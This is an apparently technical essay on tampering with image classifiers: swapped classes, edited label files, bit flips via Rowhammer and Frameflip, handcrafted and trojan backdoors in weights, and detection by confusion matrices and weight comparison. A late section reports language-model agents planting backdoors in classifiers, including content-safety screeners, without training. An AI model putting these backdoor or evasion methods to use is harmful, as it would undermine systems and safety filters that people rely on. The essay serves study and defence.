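In *DeepiSign*, Abuadbba and colleagues swapped "0" with "3" in a handwritten-digit network, "deer" with "dog" in a CIFAR-10 network, and "mouse" with "keyboard" in an ImageNet network. They state that the deep layers stayed the same, but not whether they swapped the class names or the rows of the output layer. They also don't report the accuracy after the swaps, though it is easy to estimate.

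Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two classes' shares of the test images. Let $r_A$ be the share of class A images that the original network classifies correctly, and $c_{AB}$ the share that it mistakes for class B. After the exchange, an image of class A gets the right answer only if the original network would have mistaken it for B. The loss in accuracy is therefore

$$\text{loss} = s_A\,(r_A - c_{AB}) + s_B\,(r_B - c_{BA})$$

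Other classes don't add to the loss. If the network used to mistake a horse for a deer, it now mistakes the horse for a dog, which is also wrong. The loss is at most $s_A + s_B$, and it is close to that for an accurate network that rarely confuses the two classes.

The table applies this formula to the ResNet18 networks in *DeepiSign*. The calculation assumes that each network was as accurate on both classes as on the average class, and that it never misclassified one as the other.

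| Exchange | Share of test images | Accuracy before | Estimated accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" and "3" (MNIST) | About 20% | 99.00% | 79% |
| "deer" and "dog" (CIFAR-10) | 20% | 88.40% | 71% |
| "mouse" and "keyboard" (ImageNet) | 0.2% | 67.71% | 67.6% |

Anyone who measured accuracy would notice the damage on the two ten-class data sets, but on ImageNet the loss is about 0.14 percentage points. For comparison, the same ImageNet network lost 0.08 points when the team embedded a slightly heavier version of their watermark.

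### Retraining on swapped labels

For *DeepiSign-G*, Abuadbba and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with the correct labels. They then swapped the labels of "Stop" and "Speed limit 80" in the training data and continued training.

The swapped labels produce a large loss at first. Suppose the network gives a stop sign a probability of 99.9% for "Stop" and 0.1% for "Speed limit 80". With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the labelled class's probability, the loss is about 0.001 for the true label and about 6.9 for the false one. Each update then lowers the logit for "Stop" on such images and raises the one for "Speed limit 80". Exchanging two rows of the output layer would fit the new labels almost perfectly, but training software adjusts all the layers together instead of searching for the smallest change.

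| Stage | Accuracy | "Stop" read as "80" | "80" read as "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 98.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| After one batch | 98.58% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| After five epochs (passes through the data) | 91.13% | 99.26% | 98.57% |

The sizes of the two classes explain nearly all of the 7.47-point fall. The benchmark's test set has 12,630 images of German road signs, in 43 classes of very unequal size. A per-class report in a software project listed on Ecosyste.ms gives 270 images of stop signs and 629 of signs for 80 km/h. The second number should probably be 630, because Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) kept exactly 30 images of each physical sign and never split them between the training and test sets.

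The two classes make up 900 of the 12,630 images, or 7.13%. The error rates correspond to whole numbers of signs, 268 of 270 and 621 of 630, which suggests that the team used this test set. These 889 exchanged signs account for at most 7.04 points of the fall in accuracy. Even if all 900 signs had gone from right to wrong, about 0.34 points of the fall would remain, or some 43 images of other classes. Retraining therefore slightly reduced accuracy on other classes, which simply exchanging the rows could not have done.

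Abuadbba and colleagues write that they retrained for one additional epoch and that accuracy stayed similar, but their results table lists five epochs and a fall in accuracy to 91.13%. The table is more credible, at least on accuracy, because a network can't misclassify nearly all of 900 test images and still score about 98.6%. The description in the text would fit the network after a single batch, when its weights had changed but it did not yet confuse the two signs.

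### Errors in one direction

Swapping the outputs for stop signs and speed limits also makes the network read speed limits as stop signs, which an attacker may not want. *VerIDeep*, by He and colleagues, attacked only stop signs. It started with a network of six convolutional layers and one output layer that classified 95.6% of German traffic signs correctly, and fine-tuned it on data that included malicious samples. In the "error-generic" version of the attack, any wrong answer to a stop sign counted as a success, and the network misclassified 98.6% of stop signs. In the "error-specific" version, the answer had to be "Speed limit 100", and the network gave that answer for 87.3% of stop signs.

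Any of 42 wrong labels counts as a success in the generic attack, but only one does in the specific attack, so a stop sign that the second network read as "Yield" would count as a failure. The remaining 12.7% may include both correct answers and wrong labels other than the target, so the gap does not show that the second network recognised more stop signs.

Both attacks were meant to affect only stop signs, but the results don't include the altered networks' accuracy. If no other signs were affected, accuracy on the benchmark's test set could fall by at most 2.14 percentage points, because stop signs make up 2.14% of the set. The specific attack would also show in the class that receives the misread signs. Even if the network still recognised all 450 of the test set's signs for 100 km/h, it would add about 236 stop signs to that class, and only 66% of the signs it labelled "Speed limit 100"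 would be labelled correctly.

### Disabling one class

An attacker with write access to the weights can disable a class without any training. ResNet18 computes 512 features for each image, and the logit for "Stop" is a weighted sum of them plus a bias:

$$z_{\text{Stop}} = \sum_{i=1}^{512} w_i h_i + b_{\text{Stop}}$$

Abuadbba and colleagues set all 512 of these weights to zero, or 0.005% of the network's 11 million, in a test they call "direct targeted tampering". According to the caption of their results table, they also zeroed the bias. With the weights and bias at zero, the logit for "Stop" is 0 for every picture.

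Zeroing the "Stop" logit changes a stop sign's logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 0, 2 and 1, so the classifier outputs "Speed limit 80", the former runner-up. But if the original logits were 4, –1 and –2, they become 0, –1 and –2, and the output is still "Stop". Zeroing therefore disables the class only for images where some other logit is above zero.

With 43 classes, at least one of the other 42 logits is usually positive. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, the predicted probability minus the label, as in the corner-pixel example. The probabilities and the labels each add up to 1, so these derivatives add up to zero, and training raises some rows of the output layer only by lowering others. The logits therefore tend to stay spread around zero.

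The network still classifies most other signs as it did before. For example, a yield sign's logit of 6 for "Yield" is still higher than the constant 0. A few signs that the network used to mistake for stop signs may now be classified correctly.

Abuadbba and colleagues state that the altered network misclassified stop signs, but they give neither an error rate nor an accuracy. If it misclassified all 270 stop signs in the test set, its overall accuracy would fall from 98.60% to about 96.5%. The attacker can't choose the wrong label, which depends on the image, so one stop sign may be classified as "Yield" and the next as a speed limit.

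### Wrong answers from intact weights

A classifier returns a number, and another part of the program turns it into a word. *GTSRB Visual Key* (Johns, 2025) lists the benchmark's class numbers with a picture of each sign. Class 5 is "Speed limit (80 km/h)" and class 14 is "Stop". Programs often keep such a list in a small text file next to the model. Swapping entries 5 and 14 in that file produces the same wrong answers as swapping the rows, but leaves the weight file unchanged.

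The program may also process the result further before anyone sees it, for example by discarding answers below a certain confidence. An attacker who raised that threshold for "Stop" alone would make the system ignore many stop signs. He et al. mention post-processing as one of the cloud provider's tasks, but they leave the integrity of program execution out of their threat model because other tools, such as protected areas inside a processor, already address it.

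#### Frameflip

An attacker can also damage the code that does the arithmetic. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind, called Frameflip. Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, and frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can use a shared library, OpenBLAS, for this. At many points, the library's code checks a condition and jumps to one of two places. "Jump if equal" differs from "jump if not equal" by a single bit, so flipping that bit makes the program take the wrong path every time.

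The team reversed 116 such branches one at a time and measured the accuracy of ten networks after each change. Nine branches were in the two most damaging groups for all ten networks. An attacker can therefore choose the bit without knowing anything about the victim's model. The team then carried out the attack on a real machine using Rowhammer, which flips a bit in memory by rapidly reading the cells next to it.

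| Data set | Networks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3 | 71.59–76.15% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 92.36–95.14% | 0.71–1.19% | 2.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 92.48–93.58% | 9.47–10.00% | 10.00% |
| FMNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 1 | 88.91% | 6.53% | 10.00% |

Li and colleagues explain that the results can be worse than guessing because the damaged program makes the same mistake each time instead of answering at random. Some of the figures suggest that it gave every image the same answer. On the traffic signs, 0.71% is 90 of the 12,630 test images and 1.19% is 150, and either could be the size of a single class in a set built from groups of 30. On CIFAR-10, a constant answer would score exactly 10%. A constant answer can't explain every result, because naming one ImageNet class every time would score 0.1% rather than zero.

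The flipped bit is in the copy of the library that the machine holds in memory, and the damage lasts until a restart. Comparing the model's weights with the original would show no difference. A smaller backup network that checks the main one doesn't help if it uses the same library, since the fault corrupts both.

Frameflip works only if the attacker can run a program on the same physical machine as the victim and the victim's software loads the library as a shared file instead of containing its own copy. Li and colleagues tested the attack only on networks running on ordinary processors under Linux or Unix, and did not explore whether it would work on graphics processors. Frameflip is also a crude attack that ruins accuracy on all classes at once, so a handful of test images would expose it. By contrast, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, reports that flipping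 a single bit in the weights can plant a backdoor.

#### Faults in passing values

A hardware fault can also corrupt an activation, an intermediate value that the network computes while classifying an image. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults caused by electromagnetic pulses, lists activations and stored weights as the usual targets of fault attacks on small devices. Such a fault may be transient, in which case the network classifies the next image correctly and the device retains no trace of the error.

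*TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating how often such faults cause failures, treats faults in weights and activations differently. A flipped bit in a weight gives the same corrupted number for every picture, while the effect of a flipped bit in an activation depends on the activation's value. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the second-highest bit turns a logit of 4 into almost exactly 0 but turns a logit of 1 into infinity. The first flip would make a network miss a clear stop sign, and the second could make it detect one that isn't there.

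Defences still focus on the weights. *BARE-AI* (October 2026), a hardware defence, assumes an attacker who flips bits in stored weights. That threat model does not cover Frameflip or an edited label file.

### Testing each class separately

Since whole-class errors need no trigger, any clear photograph of a stop sign will probably reveal an attack on that class. If an attack succeeds on 87.3% of stop signs, as in the weaker of the two *VerIDeep* attacks, a test with three unrelated stop signs would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But the tester has to include the right class, and ten images drawn at random from the benchmark's test set have only a 19% chance of including a stop sign.

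The standard tool is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Swapping two classes empties their diagonal cells and fills the two cells where each class is predicted as the other. A one-way attack on stop signs moves them into a single cell if the attacker chose which wrong class to output, and spreads them across the stop-sign row otherwise. Disabling a class empties its column. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the traffic-sign benchmark, offers software that displays this matrix and the misclassified images counted in each cell.

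Networks that have not been tampered with also make errors, but these are spread across many pairs of signs. In *Red Light, Green Light*, a personal project, Johns (2025) trained a series of networks on these signs and tested them on 5,328 held-out images, including 103 stop signs and 228 signs for 80 km/h. The simplest network made 183 errors, most often mistaking 50 km/h for 80 km/h, which happened 18 times. The best made 31 errors, no more than four of one kind, and recognised every stop sign. If its stop and 80 km/h outputs were completely exchanged, more than 100 stop signs would appear in a cell of the confusion matrix that had been empty.

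Overall accuracy is a much weaker signal. Without any attack, one of the networks that Johns trained scored 93.8% and the best scored 99.4%. Missing every stop sign would lower accuracy by 2 points, which could easily go unnoticed given that gap.

An average that counts all classes equally makes failures on rare classes easier to see. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) uses such a measure, the macro F1 score, for traffic signs because the test set has very different numbers of images per class. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and "macro" means a plain average over classes. If the network misses every image in one of the 43 classes, the score falls by about 2.3 points, while ordinary accuracy would fall by less than 0.5 points for a class with only 60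 test images.

Swapping class names in the label file, swapping rows of the final layer's weights and retraining on swapped labels can all produce nearly the same confusion matrix, so the tester has to inspect the weights and the label file to tell which occurred. The tester also has to run the images through the system in service, because loading the weight file on another computer would miss an edited label file or a damaged library in memory on the original machine.

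## Editing the weights of a trained model

Zeroing the output weights for one class disables that class in every picture. An attacker with the same write access can instead change the weights to alter the classifier's answer only when an image contains a trigger. This creates a backdoor like those that poisoned training images produce, but the attacker doesn't need the training data, and some of these attacks involve no training.

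### A backdoor in a single weight

In the output layer, $z = Wh + b$, suppose that one feature, $h_j$, behaves like the corner pixel of the handwritten digits: it is 0 on every clean image and takes the value $a$ whenever the trigger is present. The attacker picks a target class $t$ and raises the weight $W_{tj}$, which connects this feature to the target's logit, by an amount $\delta$. The new logit is

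$$z'_t = z_t + \delta h_j = \begin{cases} z_t & \text{on a clean image} \\ z_t + a\delta & \text{on a triggered image} \end{cases}$$

and every other logit stays the same. The edit changes the answer to a triggered image if $a\delta$ is larger than the image's margin, the amount by which the winning logit leads the target's.

In the table below, the target is "Speed limit 80", $a$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.7, so the trigger adds 7 to the middle logit. For simplicity, the original weight is 0 and the trigger affects no other feature.

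| Image | Logits before (Stop, 80, Yield) | Feature $h_j$ | Logits after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 4, 2, 1 | Stop |
| Stop sign with trigger | 4, 2, 1 | 10 | 4, 9, 1 | Speed limit 80 |
| Yield sign | 1, 0, 6 | 0 | 1, 0, 6 | Yield |
| Yield sign with trigger | 1, 0, 6 | 10 | 1, 7, 6 | Speed limit 80 |

With $\delta = 0.5$, the trigger would add only 5, which is enough to overcome the stop sign's margin of 2 but not the yield sign's margin of 6. The backdoor stays hidden only because the feature is inactive on clean images. Adding 7 to the bias for "Speed limit 80" instead would make the model classify both signs as speed limits with or without the trigger.

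Few features in a real network are zero on every clean image. If $h_j$ is 1 on clean images, the edit adds 0.7 to the middle logit of each one. The clean stop sign now has logits of 4, 2.7 and 1. The prediction is still "Stop", although its probability falls from 84.4% to 75.6%. But a blurred yield sign with logits of 1, 2.5 and 3 ends up with 1, 3.2 and 3, which changes the prediction from "Yield" to "Speed limit".

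More generally, if the feature has a value $\varepsilon$ on clean images, the edit flips every clean image whose margin is smaller than $\varepsilon\delta$. An edit that catches every triggered image and harms no clean one has to satisfy $a\delta > m_{\max}$ and $\varepsilon\delta < m_{\min}$, where $m_{\max}$ and $m_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest margins among images outside the target class. Some $\delta$ can do both only if

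$$\frac{a}{\varepsilon} > \frac{m_{\max}}{m_{\min}}$$

A large test set usually contains a few near-ties, so $m_{\min}$ is close to zero and almost any leak reduces accuracy. The new errors are all images misclassified as the target class. Lowering the target class's bias by $\varepsilon\delta$ cancels a leak that is the same on every image, but not one that varies between images.

The attacker needs a feature that responds strongly to the trigger and barely to anything else, but a trained network is unlikely to have one for an arbitrary sticker. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, looked for such features in a face classifier. They stamped an ordinary logo on some of its training pictures, found the neurons whose values changed and raised the weights from those neurons to the output. The altered network recognised only 65% of clean faces, and the logo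 worked on only 64% of stamped ones. Many neurons had responded slightly to the logo, but none strongly.

### Fitting the trigger to the network

Liu and colleagues succeeded with an attack in which the attacker first picks a neuron, then designs a trigger to activate it. The attack requires the complete model but none of its training data. Their main example was VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people.

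They first choose a neuron in a middle or late layer. Some neurons hardly react to anything in the area where the trigger will go, so they pick the neuron $n$ whose incoming weights have the largest total absolute value, $\sum_j |W_{jn}|$.

Next they build the trigger. They fix its outline and position, for example a small square, and then adjust the pixels inside it until the neuron's value $f_n$ comes as close as possible to a high target value $v$:

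$$\min_{\Delta}\; \big(v - f_n(\Delta)\big)^2$$

The method works like training, except that it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. In one test, it raised the activation of a well-connected neuron from 0 to 107, while that of a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of stamped faces with the well-connected neuron and 47.4% with the random one. Accuracy on clean images was also higher with the well-connected neuron, at 71.7% compared with 57.3%.

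The third step replaces the missing training data. For each person, the team starts from an average of many faces and adjusts the pixels until the network classifies the image as that person with high confidence. The picture rarely looks like the person, but it contains the features the network responds to, so retraining on it is enough to help the network retain its original task. Smoothing the pictures raised the altered network's clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%, probably because retraining on noisy pictures makes the network rely on the noise.

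Finally, they retrain only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. The training set contains each reconstructed image twice, once with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. In their worked example, the trigger raises the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, and retraining raises its weight to the target class from 0.5 to 1. This is the single-weight backdoor with $\delta = 0.5$, which adds 5 to the target's logit on a triggered image and 0.05 on a clean one. Retraining also reduces the other weights into the target class to offset the increase on clean images.

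#### Results on faces

In the best-known version, which used a trigger shaped like the Apple logo, VGG-Face's clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. With the trigger stamped on the picture, the network predicted the target for 95.5% of pictures of people it had been trained to recognise and 100% of pictures of strangers. The trigger probably works better on strangers because it has a smaller margin to overcome. A network trained on a person's face gives that person a high logit, but its predictions for strangers have low confidence.

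Results with fainter triggers support the same conclusion, because these triggers excite the neuron less and so make $a$ smaller. An opaque square succeeded on 98.8% of known faces and 100% of strangers' faces. At 70% transparency, it succeeded on 36.2% of known faces but 91.0% of strangers' faces.

The team had earlier tried further training that changed the weights only slightly, using pictures of strangers stamped with the trigger and no reconstructed images. The trigger then worked on 99% of those pictures but on only 36% of the people the network already knew. The small changes were apparently not enough to overcome the network's larger margins on people it knew.

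Some of the effect might come from the trigger rather than the edited weights, since a pattern can also fool an unaltered network. Liu and colleagues tested this by designing a trigger to activate the target's output directly, without retraining the network. It succeeded on 18.7% of known faces, compared with 100% for the full attack.

Retraining can even raise a model's benchmark score. The team added public ImageNet pictures to the retraining data for VGG16, a general image classifier. The altered network scored 71.0%, 2.7 percentage points higher than the original, and the trigger succeeded 99% of the time. The team used the same public data set for training and testing, and attributes such gains to overfitting. But a user choosing between the two models by that benchmark alone would have picked the one with the backdoor.

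Liu and colleagues' timings for their attack on VGG-Face add up to about 87 hours on a laptop, with 83 hours spent reconstructing the training images and less than four retraining the model. They write, however, that the attack can alter a very complex model within a day.

#### The reproduction in *DeepiSign-G*

Abuadbba and colleagues repeated the attack on VGG-Face to test their watermark. They used the published reconstructed images, a square trigger and the original retraining procedure. The target was the actor A.J. Buckley.

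| Stage | Clean accuracy | Triggered faces classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 77.84% | 0.20% |
| After one batch | 74.79% | 1.50% |
| After five epochs | 76.47% | 79.80% |

The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.37 percentage points and failed on about one triggered face in five. Liu and colleagues' earlier backdoor, with a square trigger, had succeeded on 86.8% of triggered images but lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. These results fit the trade-off in the single-weight example, where a stronger edit catches more triggered images but also causes more errors on clean ones. Differences in the training runs could also explain them.

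After a single batch, the network had lost 3 points of accuracy and the backdoor barely worked. Further training recovered about half of the lost accuracy and made the backdoor effective. Someone who tested the model halfway through would have found a slightly worse classifier and no working trigger, although the watermark check had already failed.

### Building the path by hand

Retraining is not essential. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, set the weights directly so that a signal runs from the trigger's pixels to the target's logit. They start from the fact that a single neuron can work as a logic gate. Take a neuron that replaces negative values with zero and has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. With weights of 1 and a bias of –1, its output is

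$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, a logical "and". A weight of –1 and a bias of 1 give $\max(0, 1-x)$, a logical "not". Gates like these can be combined into any rule, including "if this pattern is present, raise the score for class $t$".

Most neurons in a trained network already have a function, so the team switched neurons off one at a time and kept as candidates those whose loss did not reduce accuracy on a small sample of images. In a convolutional network, altering any one of about 90% of the filters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

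Among the candidates in each layer, the attacker selects the 3% to 10% of neurons that react most differently to clean and triggered images. The attacker then increases the weights leading into these neurons until their activations on clean and triggered images barely overlap. In the single-weight example, this corresponds to making $a$ large compared with $\varepsilon$. At the last layer, the attacker raises the weights from the selected neurons to the target class's logit. In convolutional layers, the attacker can also overwrite a filter with a small copy of the trigger, because a filter responds most strongly to the pattern it contains.

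In tests on MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and pictures of public figures, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images in every reported case and lowered accuracy on clean images by up to about 3 percentage points. On MNIST, an attack with a checkerboard trigger lowered a network's clean accuracy from 97% to 94% and succeeded on every triggered image. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 stayed at 92%, and the attack again succeeded on every triggered image.

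For the deeper networks (the ResNet18, the face network and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10), the team also adjusted the trigger to suit the network, much as Liu and colleagues do. For the ResNet18 and the face network, the team reports results only for a watermark-style pattern, not for the small corner patches used on simpler networks. It is therefore less clear that an attacker can build a path by hand for any chosen trigger in a deep network.

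On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a 100% success rate with only 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered training images for a comparable result. On an ordinary laptop, the attack took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for the face network.

### Edits by AI models

Handcrafting a backdoor used to require an expert who understood the network. In November 2026, two teams reported that general-purpose language models could edit the weights instead.

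In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to plant a backdoor in small image classifiers. The language models received the weights and a written description of the desired behaviour, but they had no training images and could not run or train the classifiers. The trigger was a white patch in the lower right corner. The table shows results for two of the five models and for ordinary retraining on poisoned images.

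| Change | Network | Weights changed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | Fully connected, MNIST | 6 (under 0.01%) | 94.99%, unchanged | 100% |
| Retraining on poisoned images | Fully connected, MNIST | 214,748 (91.33%) | 94.99% to 95.19% | 99.82% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% to 90.53% | 100% |
| Edit by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 29,769 (0.27%) | 91.96% to 69.47% | 100% |
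| Retraining on poisoned images | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | About 11.18 million (over 99.99%) | 91.96% to 90.67% | 94.58% |

All five models planted a working backdoor in the MNIST digit network with no measured loss of accuracy. MNIST is an easy case because the corners of its images are normally black. Photographs can have bright corners, and every successful edit of the ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy. Tencent Hy4 was the only model that failed to plant a working backdoor in the ResNet-18.

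DeepSeek's edit changed the fewest weights of the four successful edits to the ResNet-18, but the edited network classified 24.41% of clean pictures from other classes as "airplane", the target class, up from 1.11% before the edit. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Wang and colleagues caution that they evaluated the edited networks they had and did not measure how often a new request would succeed.

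In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit, without training, much larger models that screen images for unsafe content. When the trigger was added to images that an edited model had flagged, the model passed 93% to 100% of them as safe. The edits changed between 0.0003% (13,829 of 4.3 billion) and 0.023% of the weights, and scores on clean images moved by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale.

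### Chosen changes and random noise

Random changes to the same number of weights usually move the target's logit much less than chosen ones. Suppose that $k$ features all have the value $a$ on a triggered image. Raising the weight from each one to the target's logit by $\delta$ adds $ka\delta$ to that logit. If each weight instead goes up or down by $\delta$ at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is only $\sqrt{k}\,a\delta$. With 100 weights, the chosen edit therefore changes the logit ten times as much as a typical random one. The random change is also as likely to lower the logit as to raise it, and noise scattered over the whole network affects clean images as much as triggered ones.

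In their "arbitrary tampering" test, Abuadbba and colleagues add random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to some of the weights of a ResNet18 and a DenseNet161, a deeper network. In the ResNet18, they alter between about one and about 110,000 weights. They describe these as minor changes that would not significantly affect the model's behaviour, but they report no accuracy for the altered networks.

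The description is plausible for one weight but doubtful for 110,000. The largest filters in a ResNet18 have 4,608 weights each, and a common initialization rule gives these weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/4608}$, or about 0.02. The noise is therefore about 50 times as large as a typical starting weight. Adding noise to 1% of the weights would change about 46 in each of these filters. If the inputs are similar in size and unrelated, the noise contributes about $\sqrt{46} \approx 6.8$ units to the filter's output, compared with $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ for all the original weights together. Noise on that scale would probably ruin the classifier, but it would not give the attacker any control over the wrong answers.

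GPT-6 Astra altered fewer weights in its ResNet-18 than the largest noise test does, and that network still classified 90.53% of clean images correctly. One random change among 11 million weights usually has a negligible effect because the network adds up thousands of terms at a time, but six well-chosen changes were enough to create a backdoor in the digit network.

Adding random noise to the weights is not a good way to remove a backdoor either. Hong and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to their backdoored networks. By the time clean accuracy had dropped by 5%, the trigger still worked on at least 98% of images, because their edits to the weights were large enough to survive that much noise.

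### Can any defence be complete?

Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can catch every handcrafted backdoor, because an attacker who knows how a detector works can design the edit to evade it. The attacker also has far more freedom than someone making an adversarial example, who may change perhaps a thousand pixels by a few percent each. Researchers have proved that some defences hold within such limits, but a network has millions or billions of weights, and the attacker can set each of them to any value.

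The argument also draws on theoretical results that large enough networks can approximate any function and that checking whether a network has a given property is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For some networks with internal loops, the question is undecidable. Hong and colleagues compare a network to a compiled program from an untrusted supplier. Scanners can recognise known malicious code, but no automatic tool can find every hidden function that a programmer might invent.

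This is a strong argument against a universal detector that uses only the finished weights. It doesn't show that typical backdoors are hard to find, since NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights of their models, but no clean copy or images. The agent flagged every altered model and none of the unaltered ones. But the experiments produced only seven altered models, and nobody had designed the edits to survive such an audit, so the objection about attackers who adapt still stands.

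The argument has much less force if the owner has a trusted copy of the weights, $\theta$. The owner can then check the deployed weights $\theta'$ one by one:

$$\theta'_i = \theta_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Checking a ResNet18's weights against the publisher's original takes about 11 million simple comparisons, which a computer can finish in a fraction of a second. The NP-hardness result is irrelevant because the check doesn't analyse what the network does. Knowing about the check doesn't help an attacker, because putting a backdoor in the weights requires changing at least one of them. The check would immediately detect the six altered weights in the digit network. Similarly, a user who can't analyse a compiled program can still compare it with the publisher's original.

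Hong and colleagues consider a defender who has a clean model. They compare the distribution of its weights with that of a handcrafted model and find the two hard to tell apart. But a distribution shows only how many weights have each value, not where they are. Swapping two unequal weights doesn't change the distribution, but a defender comparing the models weight by weight would find two differences.

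Whether a trusted copy exists depends on how the attacker gained access to the model. In the main scenario of the three that Hong and colleagues describe, a customer pays an outside company to train a network, and the company plants the backdoor before delivery. The customer has never had a clean copy, so a comparison would only confirm that the backdoored model hasn't changed since it arrived. Hong and colleagues suggest that the company supply a cryptographic proof that it trained the network as agreed, though they acknowledge that this is currently difficult.

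In another scenario, an attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again. In the third, an employee alters a model that the company already uses. An original probably exists in both cases. A user who compares the re-uploaded file with the first publisher's version, or a company that compares its model with an approved backup, will find the edit as long as the reference copy is genuine. The check doesn't show whether a difference is harmful, because a model fails it if it has a backdoor or if a single weight has been rounded in its last decimal place.

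## Flipping single bits of weights in memory

When a classifier program starts, it copies the weights from a file into memory and computes with that copy. A hardware fault can change the copy without changing the file, so comparing the file with the publisher's original won't reveal the change. One changed bit can ruin a classifier or plant a backdoor in it. The outcome depends largely on how the computer stores numbers and on which bit changes.

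### What one bit is worth

Quantized networks, which store weights in fewer bits to save space, often use 8-bit integers. A weight is then

$$w = (-128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0)\,q$$

where each $b$ is 0 or 1 and $q$ is a step size that many weights share. With a step of 0.01, the integer 75 stands for a weight of 0.75. Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step. Flipping the top bit moves it by 128 steps, in this case from 0.75 to –0.53. No flip can take the weight outside the range from –1.28 to 1.27.

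Floating-point numbers cover a far wider range. They consist of a sign bit $s$, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $m$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-c} \times (1+m)$$

The constant $c$ is 15 in the 16-bit format, whose exponent has 5 bits, and 127 in the 32-bit format, whose exponent has 8. If exponent bit $k$, counting from 0 at the lowest bit, changes from 0 to 1, the exponent grows by $2^k$ and the weight is multiplied by $2^{2^k}$. For the lowest exponent bit, this factor is 2. For the highest, it is 65,536 in the 16-bit format and about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in the 32-bit format.

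| Format | Flipped bit | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | Lowest | 0.74 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | Top | –0.53 |
| 16-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 49,152 |
| 32-bit floating point | Second-highest fraction bit | 0.875 |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | –0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | About $2.55 \times 10^{38}$ |

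A backdoor needs a weight change of intermediate size, as an example from Li and colleagues' *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* shows. The example works like the single-weight backdoor above, with a weight of 0.75 and a feature that is 0.1 on a clean image and 10 on a triggered one. Raising the weight to 1.5 adds 0.075 to the target's logit on the clean image and 7.5 on the triggered one. Raising it to 49,152 would add about 4,915 on the clean image, so the network would assign nearly every image to the target class. Raising it to 0.875 would add only 1.25 even with the trigger.

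To find out how large the change can be, the team replaced the output-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one at a time, with values from 1 to 40. Many weights could take a value between 1 and 30 with little loss of accuracy, but noticeably fewer could take 40. A single bit flip can't produce most of these values. The highest exponent bit of a positive weight below 1 is 0. Flipping that bit usually gives an extremely large number, while flipping any other exponent bit leaves the weight below 2. For example, one flip can turn 0.3 into 1.2 or 0.1 into 1.6.

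### Flips that destroy accuracy

Like Frameflip, most research on flipping weights in memory relies on an effect called Rowhammer. Memory cells store bits as electrical charge, and rapid, repeated access to one row of cells makes charge leak from cells in a neighbouring row until some of their bits flip.

*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) distinguishes attacks that reduce accuracy to chance, attacks that plant a backdoor and attacks that change the answer for one chosen image. The bit-flip attack, an early attack on quantized networks, is of the first kind. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues explain in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) that the attacker uses the true weights and a batch of test images to calculate which flip would raise the loss most, makes that flip and repeats. A later attack, DeepHammer, used such a search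 and flipped the bits with Rowhammer.

Abumandour and colleagues ran the original search on six 8-bit networks and reduced four of them to the accuracy of random guessing within 6 to 19 flips. These figures assume that every chosen bit flips. The attack typically needs several flips because each one can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps.

*Terminal Brain Damage*, a 2019 simulation study of floating-point networks, found that a single flip in the highest exponent bit of a weight could reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced such flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. They found eight flippable bits in the parts of an NVIDIA A6000's memory that they examined, and tried four of them on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights.

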